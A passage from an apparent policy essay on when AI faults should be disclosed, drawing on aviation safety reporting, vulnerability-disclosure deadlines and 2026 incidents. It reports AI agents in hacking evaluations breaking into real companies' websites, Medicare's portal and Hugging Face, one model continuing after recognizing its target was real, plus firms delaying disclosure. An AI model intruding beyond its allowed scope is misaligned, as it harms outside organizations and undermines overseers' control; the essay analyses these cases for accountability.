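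The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to pay for a reporting system and asked NASA to run it, because NASA doesn't punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it works. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without identifying anyone, to an organization that can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that crews could misread in bad weather. Staff return the part of the form with the reporter's name, destroy the original report, and put selected reports in a public database.

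The returned slip proves that the reporter filed. The FAA will not fine reporters or suspend their certificates over a violation if it was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. They must also have filed within 10 days and have no violation on record from the previous five years.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA ASRS acknowledges that nobody can count the crashes this prevented. But the numbers show that people will keep reporting their own mistakes to an organization they trust. The FAA still believes that secrecy encourages reports. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October order that generally exempts information volunteered to a joint government-industry safety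 team from freedom-of-information requests. The order doesn't protect information about possible crimes, falsification or reckless conduct, and the FAA may still publish findings with the identities removed.

AI developers would have trouble copying this. Thousands of pilots could have written an anonymous report about a near miss at a busy airport, but only a handful of companies could have written one about a frontier model escaping its test environment, so readers would soon guess which. The FAA can also encourage pilots to report by waiving suspensions it could otherwise impose. No American agency licenses AI developers, who probably fear lawsuits and lost customers most, and no agency can spare them those.

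ASRS-style reporting suits deployers better than developers. There are thousands of deployers, and many see the same faults. A clinic that attached an outdated drug table to a model might well admit it to a neutral body that promised not to name the clinic. That body would need funding and staff who understand both medicine and AI models. If it followed ASRS, which has no power to correct hazards itself, it would also need to alert someone who does.

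Even in aviation, confidentiality conceals the reporter's identity much more than the hazard. Anyone can search the database of anonymized reports. The immunity doesn't extend to accidents, which a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates and explains in public. A child hospitalized after a wrong dose is more like a crash than a near miss, so the aviation model gives little support for keeping that case quiet.

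### The case for regulators releasing more

In *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, Morten (2023) argues that most major federal regulators, including the EPA, the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), may release at least some of the trade secrets that companies give them in confidence. Congress has barred some agencies from doing so, notably the Federal Trade Commission. The prevailing view, according to Written Description's *Christopher Morten* (2022), is that federal agencies generally can't disclose these secrets, because the Trade Secrets Act of 1948 seems to make that a crime. Morten argues that this view is mostly wrong. The law can make disclosure complicated and expensive without forbidding it.

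One of his examples is from 1941, when FDA inspectors found deadly contamination in sulfathiazole, an antibiotic made by Winthrop Chemical. Winthrop had put tablet machines for two different drugs side by side, and it falsely told customers that the problem was a less serious one with tablets disintegrating. The FDA publicized both the contamination and the layout of the machines, which Winthrop had kept secret. A recall alone would have protected the patients, but publicizing the layout showed other manufacturers what to avoid. The FDA went on to require manufacturing controls across the industry.

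Morten proposes "bounded gardens" instead of having agencies publish everything. These are collections of company secrets that a regulator opens to safety researchers and other credible noncommercial users, who must agree not to exploit the material commercially or pass it on. He argues that a trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, and a researcher who measures how often a product fails isn't a competitor. Trade-secret law, in his view, was never meant to protect a company from losing sales because of such findings. He cites a case about pesticide data in which the Supreme Court reasoned that losing profits because buyers learn of harmful side effects does not amount to the taking of a trade secret.

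One objection is that companies will stop confiding in regulators. Morten replies that regulators seldom depend on goodwill, since they can demand information through inspections and subpoenas, or refuse to approve a product without it. This is a good answer for drugs and aircraft but a weaker one for AI, because the state laws require companies to report so few events that an agency will learn of most near misses only if a company volunteers them.

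How much an agency should keep secret depends on how it got the information. When a clinic volunteers an account of its own mistake, the agency should follow the aviation approach and publish the lesson without the clinic's name. Secrecy does less to encourage candor when the law compels a developer to report, so vetted researchers should be able to study those reports. SB 53, however, gives compulsory reports the stronger secrecy that suits voluntary ones.

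### Whistleblowers

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 turns the preference for narrower audiences into a legal rule. It protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. Whistleblowers may report inside the company first or go straight to an authority. Under Article 15, those who go public keep their protection only in certain situations:

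- They have already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, or six in justified cases.
- They reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- They reasonably believe that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because somebody may destroy the evidence or the authority is involved.

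In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 grants immunity for confidential reports to officials and attorneys, and for court filings under seal. It is narrower than the European rule because it doesn't protect people who go public, however long the agency fails to act. SB 53 has its own whistleblower protections, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify.

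The European directive and the Defend Trade Secrets Act both protect individuals. An engineer who tells an authority that a clinic is illegally hiding a dangerous fault may be safe from punishment, but neither law protects a developer that publishes the same facts in its own name. A developer could still voluntarily follow the directive's order of disclosure, and a court might view it more favorably as a result. It should not copy the waiting period, since three months of wrong doses would be indefensible and the exception for imminent danger would apply long before then.

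### When telling a regulator is not enough

A regulator may have the information and fail to use it in time. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB found 15,214 earlier cases of helicopters and commercial aircraft flying close together near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time. The NTSB concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA did too little analysis and took no timely action, even though local controllers had raised concerns.

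Airlines and pilots could have done more with those 15,214 records than passengers, who could have done little, particularly since the pilots' charts didn't show the helicopter routes that crossed their approach. So when a regulator is too slow, the developer should tell others who can act, which may not mean the whole public. The developer can find out early whether the regulator will be too slow by asking what it will do and by what date. A reply that only acknowledges the report doesn't answer that question. If the regulator plans to meet in two weeks and the model is giving wrong doses now, the developer has to warn people itself.

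Sometimes the agency that receives a report has no power to act on it. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach. An office can accept a voluntary report about such a break-in and still be unable to order anything. Until an agency can make a developer or deployer fix the fault, reporting to it mainly leaves a record. This may change in California. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026) describes an order that Governor Gavin Newsom issued in September after alarm over rogue AI incidents, and in November the state announced its next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight.

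People exposed to a fault need to know about it if only they can protect themselves. Even a fast and powerful regulator can't check a bank customer's account, take a child to the doctor or delete a faulty model from somebody's laptop. The regulator may be best placed to warn them, because an official warning is less likely to look like an attempt to shift blame, and it saves the developer from publishing anything its customer could sue over. The developer should ask for this warning when it reports the fault. If the regulator refuses or stalls, the developer should publish the hazard, who is exposed and what they can do, but leave the clinic's logs with the regulator.

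## Deadlines for going public: the practice in software security

A developer that has told a clinic or a regulator about a fault still has to decide how long to wait before telling anyone else. Security researchers face the same decision when they find a flaw in another company's software. They usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they first tell the software's maker privately, then publish once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. This is the most developed practice for ending secrecy on a timetable, and AI developers already use it when their models find flaws in other people's code.

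### How it works

Suppose a researcher discovers that a program for storing hospital records lets strangers read patients' files. The usual steps are these:

1. The researcher reproduces the flaw, and preferably a colleague checks the result.
2. The researcher sends the maker a private report with the affected versions, instructions for reproducing the flaw and, if possible, a suggested repair. The clock starts.
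3. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch. If it doesn't answer, the researcher may turn to a coordinator, an outside body that puts finders in touch with makers.
4. The researcher publishes when the patch comes out or the deadline passes.
5. Some researchers hold back the full technical details for a few more weeks, so that hospitals can install the patch before attackers learn how the flaw works.

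The traditional deadline is 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish it. For more than a decade its researchers had let software makers choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). A maker has little reason to hurry if it believes only it and the researcher know about a flaw, but attackers often find the same flaws. The team chose 90 days as a demanding but achievable deadline for makers.

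By July 2025, Project Zero had set its disclosure deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One software maker responded 40 percent faster over seven years. Some of the improvement may have come at the expense of other people's reports, since Project Zero acknowledges that certain makers prioritize the flaws it reports over those reported without a deadline.

One objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero answered that turning one of its reports into a working attack took a lot of skill and effort, and that anyone who could do this could find other flaws to use. That answer is less convincing now that AI models can do much of the work of building an attack.

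### Why 90 days is becoming too long

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero announced that it would cut its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI has made it easier for attackers to find flaws and to work out from a patch what it repairs. The team used to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, so that users had time to install the patch. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a flaw patched on day 47 would be published on day 77. The team has now dropped this waiting period because attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as the patch appears.

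Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains open-source web software, had the same experience in August. He proposed a fix in public and within minutes saw strangers probing his server for the flaw. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) adds that his AI agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw.

The software makers Project Zero consulted objected to cutting the deadline immediately. They feared that attackers would get details of unfixed flaws, that engineers might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. The team therefore phased in the cut. It still refused to give less severe flaws more time, because severity affects how much damage an attack does but not how likely an attacker is to find the flaw.

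### OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's

OpenAI and Anthropic have very different rules for flaws they find in other companies' software. The table compares OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, whose new deadlines apply to reports made from January 1, 2027.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
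| Normal deadline | None; it usually publishes only with the maker's consent | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | It may publish without consent | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| The maker doesn't respond | It may publish or tell a third party, such as a government agency | It aims to go to a coordinator after 15 days, and publishes at the deadline |
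| The maker is working on a fix | No set rule | A possible 14 more days |
| Full technical details | No set delay | Usually 30 days after a patch |

OpenAI may also publish without consent if the maker is unlikely to act properly, if the law requires disclosure, or if disclosure is essential to protect people's safety, OpenAI's property or the public interest, among other things. These grounds are broad enough to cover almost any dangerous flaw. But OpenAI decides when they apply, so a maker that wants to delay might persuade it not to publish. OpenAI has a separate timetable for incidents involving its own models.

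Anthropic's policy gives the maker a date to plan around, though Anthropic can move it for a compelling security reason or an unusually complex repair. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives much the same reasons as Project Zero for moving away from a 90-day deadline. Models can now help write fixes, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic will negotiate a longer schedule for flaws in critical infrastructure and in the specifications that many programs share.

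The new deadlines don't cover flaws that AI has found and no human has reviewed. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those flaws. The gap could be large, because well over half of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November 2026 went to maintainers without an independent check.

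Neither policy releases a developer from a contract. OpenAI's policy covers software that OpenAI buys from suppliers, but by its own terms the policy creates no contract and nobody may rely on it. If OpenAI learned of a flaw from a supplier's confidential audit report, the supplier could still object to publication under their agreement. A developer can use a deadline as a defense against the other party to a contract only if that party has accepted the deadline.

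### Project Glasswing's secrecy terms

A dispute in spring 2026 showed what happens when a contract has no such provision. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model unusually good at finding software flaws. The program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important systems before attackers had similar models. Partners included Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

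At first the partners had to keep their findings inside the program. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* reports that Anthropic told Reuters there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA", but that partners had asked for confidentiality and their agreements included it. According to Quartz, partners asked for it because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and thought attackers might single them out if their involvement became known.

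Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, worried about the organizations left out. In a letter included in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), he argued that a large hospital or utility that learns of a flaw through Mythos should be able to tell smaller ones, which often run similar software. "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others", he wrote. He accepted some vetting of who receives the information, and asked OpenAI to follow the same principle in its own security program.

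Anthropic changed the terms in May. Partners may now reveal that they take part, and may share findings, tools and code at their discretion. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* lists the permitted recipients as security teams at other firms, government agencies, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. Partners must still follow the norms of responsible disclosure, which means allowing time for patches and leaving out details that attackers could use.

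Anthropic had started telling partners about the new terms the week before Gottheimer's letter of May 18, according to Quartz, citing Reuters. His office presents the change as a response to the letter, which may have helped make the change public but can't have started it. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security Technology suspected a commercial motive, since OpenAI had just announced a rival program, Daybreak.

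Zhang also objected that "at its own discretion" is vague, and that a partner may not know which other organizations have the same flaw. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that partners still learn of dangers first and everyone else depends on partners to tell them. The new terms allow partners to warn others but don't require them to.

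The partners' fears were reasonable but didn't justify terms this broad. A bank that worries about becoming a target needs its name and the unfixed flaws in its own systems kept secret. It loses little if one hospital warns another about a flaw in software they both bought. Terms that protected names and unfixed flaws but let partners warn others who were exposed would have met most of both sides' concerns from the beginning.

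### Many reports and few patches

Anthropic has also used its models to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard gives the following totals for November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 5,087 |
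| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Only about one reported flaw in eight has a known patch. Critics had noticed the problem in June, when the figures were much smaller. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity's post for the security company VulnCheck, identified ten flaws that were still secret after Anthropic's own 90-day deadline and 168 more that would reach it within a month. Garrity also complained of missing identification numbers and of severity ratings with no explanation of how they were calculated.

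Garrity also thought the policy contradicted itself, because it committed Anthropic to publishing details as soon as a patch came out but also to waiting longer before publishing "full technical details". The revised policy keeps both statements. They are compatible if Anthropic publishes a summary first and the technical account later, but the policy could be clearer about this.

Anthropic had answered part of this in its May update, before the critics wrote. It explained that publishing details early would endanger users, that most reports were still within the 90 days, and that it probably missed some patches because maintainers don't always announce them. It also conceded that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

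The timing explanation has since become much weaker. By Garrity's count, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by late May. Even if every patch on the November dashboard fixed one of those flaws, about 60 percent still had no known patch more than five months later. Some may have been false alarms, since many had no outside review, but the main reason is probably that maintainers are overloaded.

By November the dashboard included the identifier whose absence Garrity had found oddest, and many others. Anthropic also admitted that it had not published some serious flaws after their 90-day deadlines had passed. It gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. A company can evidently not keep to a deadline it has publicly set for others, even when the flaws aren't in its own product.

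Shorter deadlines won't increase the hours maintainers can work. Anthropic tries to help by sending suggested patches and agreeing on a pace with maintainers before it sends a large batch of reports. In June, about 20 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, launched Akrites. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse*, it gives critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process.

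For each flaw on the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but changing them would produce a different hash, so readers can check that what Anthropic eventually publishes is what it originally recorded. An AI developer could do the same with a confidential incident report and later prove that it hadn't rewritten the report. The hash wouldn't prove when the developer learned of the incident. Anthropic's dates come from its own records, and it acknowledges that some are earlier than the date it computed the hash. A developer that wanted to prove the date would have to give the hash to someone else that same day.

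### The EU's reporting deadlines

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has set compulsory reporting deadlines for makers of digital products. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs as examples of these products. The deadlines apply to flaws that attackers are already exploiting and to severe incidents that affect a product's security.

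*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the timetable for these reports. The product's maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, and a fuller notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, while the one on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national response team, which passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, though it may delay this in exceptional circumstances.

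A 24-hour deadline is realistic because the Act requires very little on the first day. A company can report that attackers are exploiting a flaw before it knows the cause or has a fix. Because the law requires the report, the standard exception in confidentiality contracts covers it, even if the company learned of the attack from a customer's confidential complaint.

These reports go to authorities, though, and exploitation under the Act requires a malicious actor. If thieves are using a trick to get account details out of a bank's AI app, the maker may well have to report it. A medication app that gives wrong doses by itself doesn't meet that requirement, because nobody is attacking it.

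### What should start and stop the clock for an AI fault

The trick that exposes a bank's records resembles an ordinary software flaw. A thief has to discover it, and the developer may be able to block it. Keeping it secret for a few weeks can make sense, because secrecy gives customers some protection in the meantime.

Keeping the dosing fault secret doesn't protect anyone from it. The fault is most like a software flaw that attackers are already exploiting, because people are already getting hurt, and even Anthropic's seven days would be too long to leave other clinics unwarned. The developer needs time to confirm the fault and reach the clinics, which should take hours or a few days. Waiting beyond that for a repair would lead to more wrong doses.

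The repair may take a long time. A programmer can often close a security hole by changing a few lines, then repeat the attack to check the fix. A harmful tendency in a model is harder to isolate. The developer may have to retrain the model, and can then test thousands of dosing questions and still miss the phrasing that brings the error back. If the deadline for going public depended on the tendency being gone, the fault could stay secret indefinitely. If it depended on the developer announcing a repair, the developer would have an incentive to announce one too early.

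Project Zero had a milder version of this problem. It often exchanged several messages with a maker about whether a flaw counted as fixed, and Silvanovich notes that this was especially difficult for code that the maker doesn't ship to users. Hosted AI models aren't shipped to users either. Under the new policy, the team still tracks repairs but publishes on the same date whether or not the flaw has been fixed.

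A fixed deadline works well for warning people about an AI fault but badly for publishing the technical details. Suppose no filter reliably blocks the trick that unlocks bank records. The banks' customers still need a warning by the deadline, but the exact wording of the trick should stay restricted until the developer has withdrawn the faulty version or outside testers have failed to get past the new safeguard. Instructions that a model has produced for making a biological weapon should have no publication date, since no patch will make them harmless.

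In 2025, Project Zero tried publishing in two stages. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it named the maker and the product and gave the deadline, without describing the flaw (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). An AI developer could similarly announce that it was investigating a model's dosing answers and advise people to check any dose with a pharmacist. An early announcement would be riskier for the bank trick, given how little Madhavapeddy's agents needed to find an exploit. The developer should notify the banks first, and any public notice should describe the precaution and reveal as little as possible about the method.

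Deciding when a disclosure deadline starts is harder for AI than in software security, where a researcher normally reports a flaw that somebody has already reproduced. An AI fault may first appear as a single complaint from a clinic. Starting the clock at the first complaint would make developers spend time on false alarms, but waiting until they confirm the cause would let them delay by investigating slowly. It is better to start when the developer has credible evidence of the failure, such as a transcript showing a wrong dose, even if the cause is still unknown. The EU's 24-hour warning and New York's reporting rule both start at a similarly early stage.

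In software, the researcher who sets the deadline usually has no stake in the flawed product. A developer that finds a fault in its own model would set its own deadline, and it could always find a reason to extend it. Somebody else, such as a regulator or the clinic that reported the fault, should therefore know the date and be free to publish when it passes.

Extensions should be possible but rare. Project Zero had granted only ten exceptions in 2,103 cases by July 2025. The longest, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors that makers could not repair quickly. Many faults in AI models will be similarly hard to repair quickly, so developers will have a plausible case for extra time far more often than software makers do. They should get extra time to repair the fault and to publish the technical details. An extension should never postpone the warning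 to clinics, which can stop using the dosing feature the same day.

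## When an outside evaluator knows first: the test incidents of 2026

An outside evaluator is well placed to hold a developer to a deadline because it may learn of a fault as early as the developer does. But it may also work for the developer's competitors, and one fault can concern them all. In 2026, models from four developers broke into real companies' systems during tests run by one evaluator. The public learned of the break-ins through four announcements spread over seven weeks.

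### One evaluator, four announcements

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes the evaluator, Irregular, as a startup that top AI labs trust to test their most advanced models. In its hacking exercises, a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models that they had no internet access, but in some tests they did. One of the made-up companies had the same name as a real website. Some models found the site, took it for part of the exercise and broke in.

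Google's incidents happened in May and Anthropic's earliest in April, but nobody noticed them for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the company began searching its test records only after OpenAI announced on July 21 that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic started the search two days later and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Out of 141,006 runs, it found six in which Claude had got into real systems, which belonged to three organizations. On July 27 it told Irregular and tried to reach the organizations. It got through to two, and neither had detected the break-in.

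Anthropic knew about its case before the evaluator, Irregular, and told it. OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular, which notified the company on July 29, according to OpenAI (2026), two days after hearing from Anthropic. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July, which is consistent with what happened at Meta and Google, but it was Anthropic that told Irregular. A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to August 5. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its case on September 18.

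| Developer | How it learned | When it told the public | How it explained the break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, July 23 and 24 | July 30 | A misunderstanding with Irregular left the tests online |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, July 29 | August 4 | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | August 5 | Irregular's misconfiguration |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked | Mistaken identity, not misalignment |

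Anthropic and OpenAI each went public in about six days, even though the facts were still coming in. Anthropic wrote that it would correct its account if details changed, and OpenAI noted that Irregular's audit was still under way. Meta was probably about as quick, though the exact day it learned is not public.

These dates are also good evidence for public disclosure. OpenAI's July 21 announcement was about a different break-in in a different test environment, but within eight days it had led to the discovery of intrusions that had gone unnoticed since the spring. A private message through the Frontier Model Forum might have prompted Anthropic to make the same search, but neither Irregular nor the hacked companies belong to the Forum. An evaluator that hasn't heard about a failure elsewhere has no particular reason to check its own tests for one.

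### Google's explanation

Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) relays Google's reasons for not disclosing the incident, drawing on Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, and the *Journal*'s reporting. Gemini used login details that it had guessed or found online to enter three websites it mistook for part of the test, and it stopped each time. Google called this "mistaken identity". It had not disclosed the incident because it did not consider the behavior an example of misalignment, which roughly means a model pursuing something its developer did not intend. Google says it made sure the three companies knew. It also said the break-ins did no damage, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

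Google's classification is plausible as a description of what happened. Anthropic took much the same view of its own incidents, which it considered closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it published within a week. The classification explains why Gemini attacked the wrong computers, but it doesn't justify keeping the attacks from the public, because an intrusion causes the same problem for the affected company whatever the intruder believed.

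Outsiders also badly want to know whether a model stops when it realizes that its target is real. Anthropic's three models behaved differently. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized that it was probably attacking a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warned against reading much into the three incidents because they weren't a controlled comparison. Gemini's three incidents would have added to a very small body of evidence, and by Google's account they would have been encouraging.

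The delay probably put few people in danger. Anthropic had already made the general hazard public on July 30, so people knew it existed and developers knew what to check, and Irregular had disabled the affected test. Google was withholding its own name and its model's conduct, which mattered mainly for judging the risk. Constantin points out that four labs independently losing control of four models would be evidence about what models can do, whereas one badly configured test would be evidence about how labs manage a supplier. Readers needed a complete list of the developers to tell which had happened, and they did not get one until September 18.

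The public account is still incomplete. Thubron (2026), in *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*, notes that Google has named neither the companies nor the version of Gemini. Keeping the companies' names private is reasonable, since attackers could target them for their weak passwords. It is less clear whom Google protects by withholding the model version.

### What Irregular could have said

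Irregular said the least, although it was the only company that knew about all four developers. On August 7, a reporter asked whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later told Sabin that it had notified every relevant developer in late July. If that is correct, it already knew about Google when the reporter asked.

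A week later Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It said it had timed the post "to follow public comments from all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly until five weeks after the post. Further down, Irregular wrote more accurately of letting "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures. Anyone who read the opening lines on August 14 would have concluded that the customers who had already commented were the only ones involved.

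The available evidence doesn't show that a secrecy clause caused the delay. Neither Irregular nor the developers mentioned one in their public explanations, and the terms of their contracts have not been made public. Irregular wrote that it had waited out of respect for its customers' processes, which could mean a contractual duty or ordinary deference to clients. The arrangements seem to have been loose. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the labs had never fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards. OpenAI promised clearer processes for notifying it of incidents, and Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share transcripts. The companies had left it unclear whether a test was connected to the internet, so they may well have left it unclear who would announce an accident.

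The companies also had legal reasons to keep quiet. None of them would tell Martin whether the hacked organizations were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch. Fischer and Presta note that the main American hacking statute requires proof of intentional access, and that there is no clear culprit when an AI system acts by itself. A lawyer would probably have advised any of these companies to say little.

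Information about the incident belonged to different companies. Irregular could publish the open connection, the badly chosen name and the dates of the faulty test. Google controlled the information about what Gemini did, and the company that ran the hacked website controlled the information about the site's identity and weaknesses. Irregular could therefore have announced by early August, without revealing any client's secrets, that one of its tests had been connected to the internet by mistake and that it had told every client who used the test.

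Whether to give the number of clients is harder to decide. So few companies build frontier models that saying "four clients", with three already named, would have led reporters to guess that Google was the fourth. That would have harmed Google modestly, and declining to answer the question on August 7 had already encouraged the same guess.

Security experts were unimpressed by the post. Irregular gave no total number of incidents, referring only to "a handful" of cases. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey: "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." He also objected that several incidents with a common cause are still several incidents. The two published accounts support him, since Irregular traced the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic described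 three incidents in three different scenarios. One of the article's complaints seems unfair, however, because Irregular does state that the affected parties were notified, though it doesn't give a date.

The two companies' figures for how often this happened are compatible. Irregular put the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. Irregular also argued that the episode showed nothing notable about any particular model's abilities or behavior, since most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. That is a fair point about abilities, but the claim about behavior is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which one model stopped and another didn't.

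The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, handled a similar accident differently that same week. It was testing models with internet access deliberately switched on. On July 28 its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour. It counted 19 events outside the agreed scope, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It told OpenAI on August 3, slower than Irregular, which took two days, but by the next day both AISI and OpenAI had published. OpenAI attributed the other events to "another lab", while AISI named the models, said when it had detected the activity and committed to an independent review. Martin identifies the other lab's model as Anthropic's Mythos 5. The public therefore got the whole list at once from the evaluator rather than piecemeal from its clients.

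Unlike Irregular, AISI is part of a government and doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests. But it still needs those companies to share unreleased models, so it too had something to lose by being frank.

### Hugging Face, Medicare and the wiki

OpenAI had three other incidents in 2026 that did not involve Irregular, and it handled each one differently.

The developer was most open about the Hugging Face breach. It made the announcement itself, reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigate. The Next Web reports that the developer followed a traditional procedure for security incidents.

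The Australian case went much worse. An OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the break-in to tell the government, and then did so by emailing an inbox meant for the general public. OpenAI later apologized and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation ended.

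The Australian government should have been the easiest audience to choose. It ran the portal, so it could check what the agent had touched and close the gap, and telling it would not have made anything public. Early findings are often wrong, which is a good reason to delay a press release but a poor reason to delay telling a system's owner about an intrusion, because the owner has its own records and can help establish what happened. The news was sent to a public inbox, but telling the right organization isn't enough if nobody with authority there reads the message.

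The wiki incident had no obvious victim, since OpenAI's agents had written their roughly 18,000 posts on a site that nobody was using. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, and not as a security incident.

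OpenAI's explanation is odd beside Google's, because Google kept quiet about a break-in on the grounds that it was not misalignment, while OpenAI didn't treat the wiki as urgent on the grounds that it was misalignment. Both distinctions are real, and an engineer trying to prevent a recurrence needs them, because a break-in like Google's calls for better test environments and misalignment calls for better training. But they are useless for deciding what to disclose, since a company can find a label for any incident that justifies saying less about it. It would be better to ask who was affected, what they can still do, and whether outsiders would judge the risk differently if they knew about the incident.

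OpenAI said that it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behavior, and promised a framework within weeks. On September 16 it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new reporting process with voluntary targets of six and twelve business days (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The targets look achievable if measured from when a company learns of an incident to when it announces it. Anthropic and OpenAI both took four business days to announce the Irregular incidents, before any such target existed. Google took about three times the twelve-day target, and OpenAI's month of silence toward Australia would also have exceeded it. OpenAI set the targets for itself and can revise them.

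### The AI Office's inquiry

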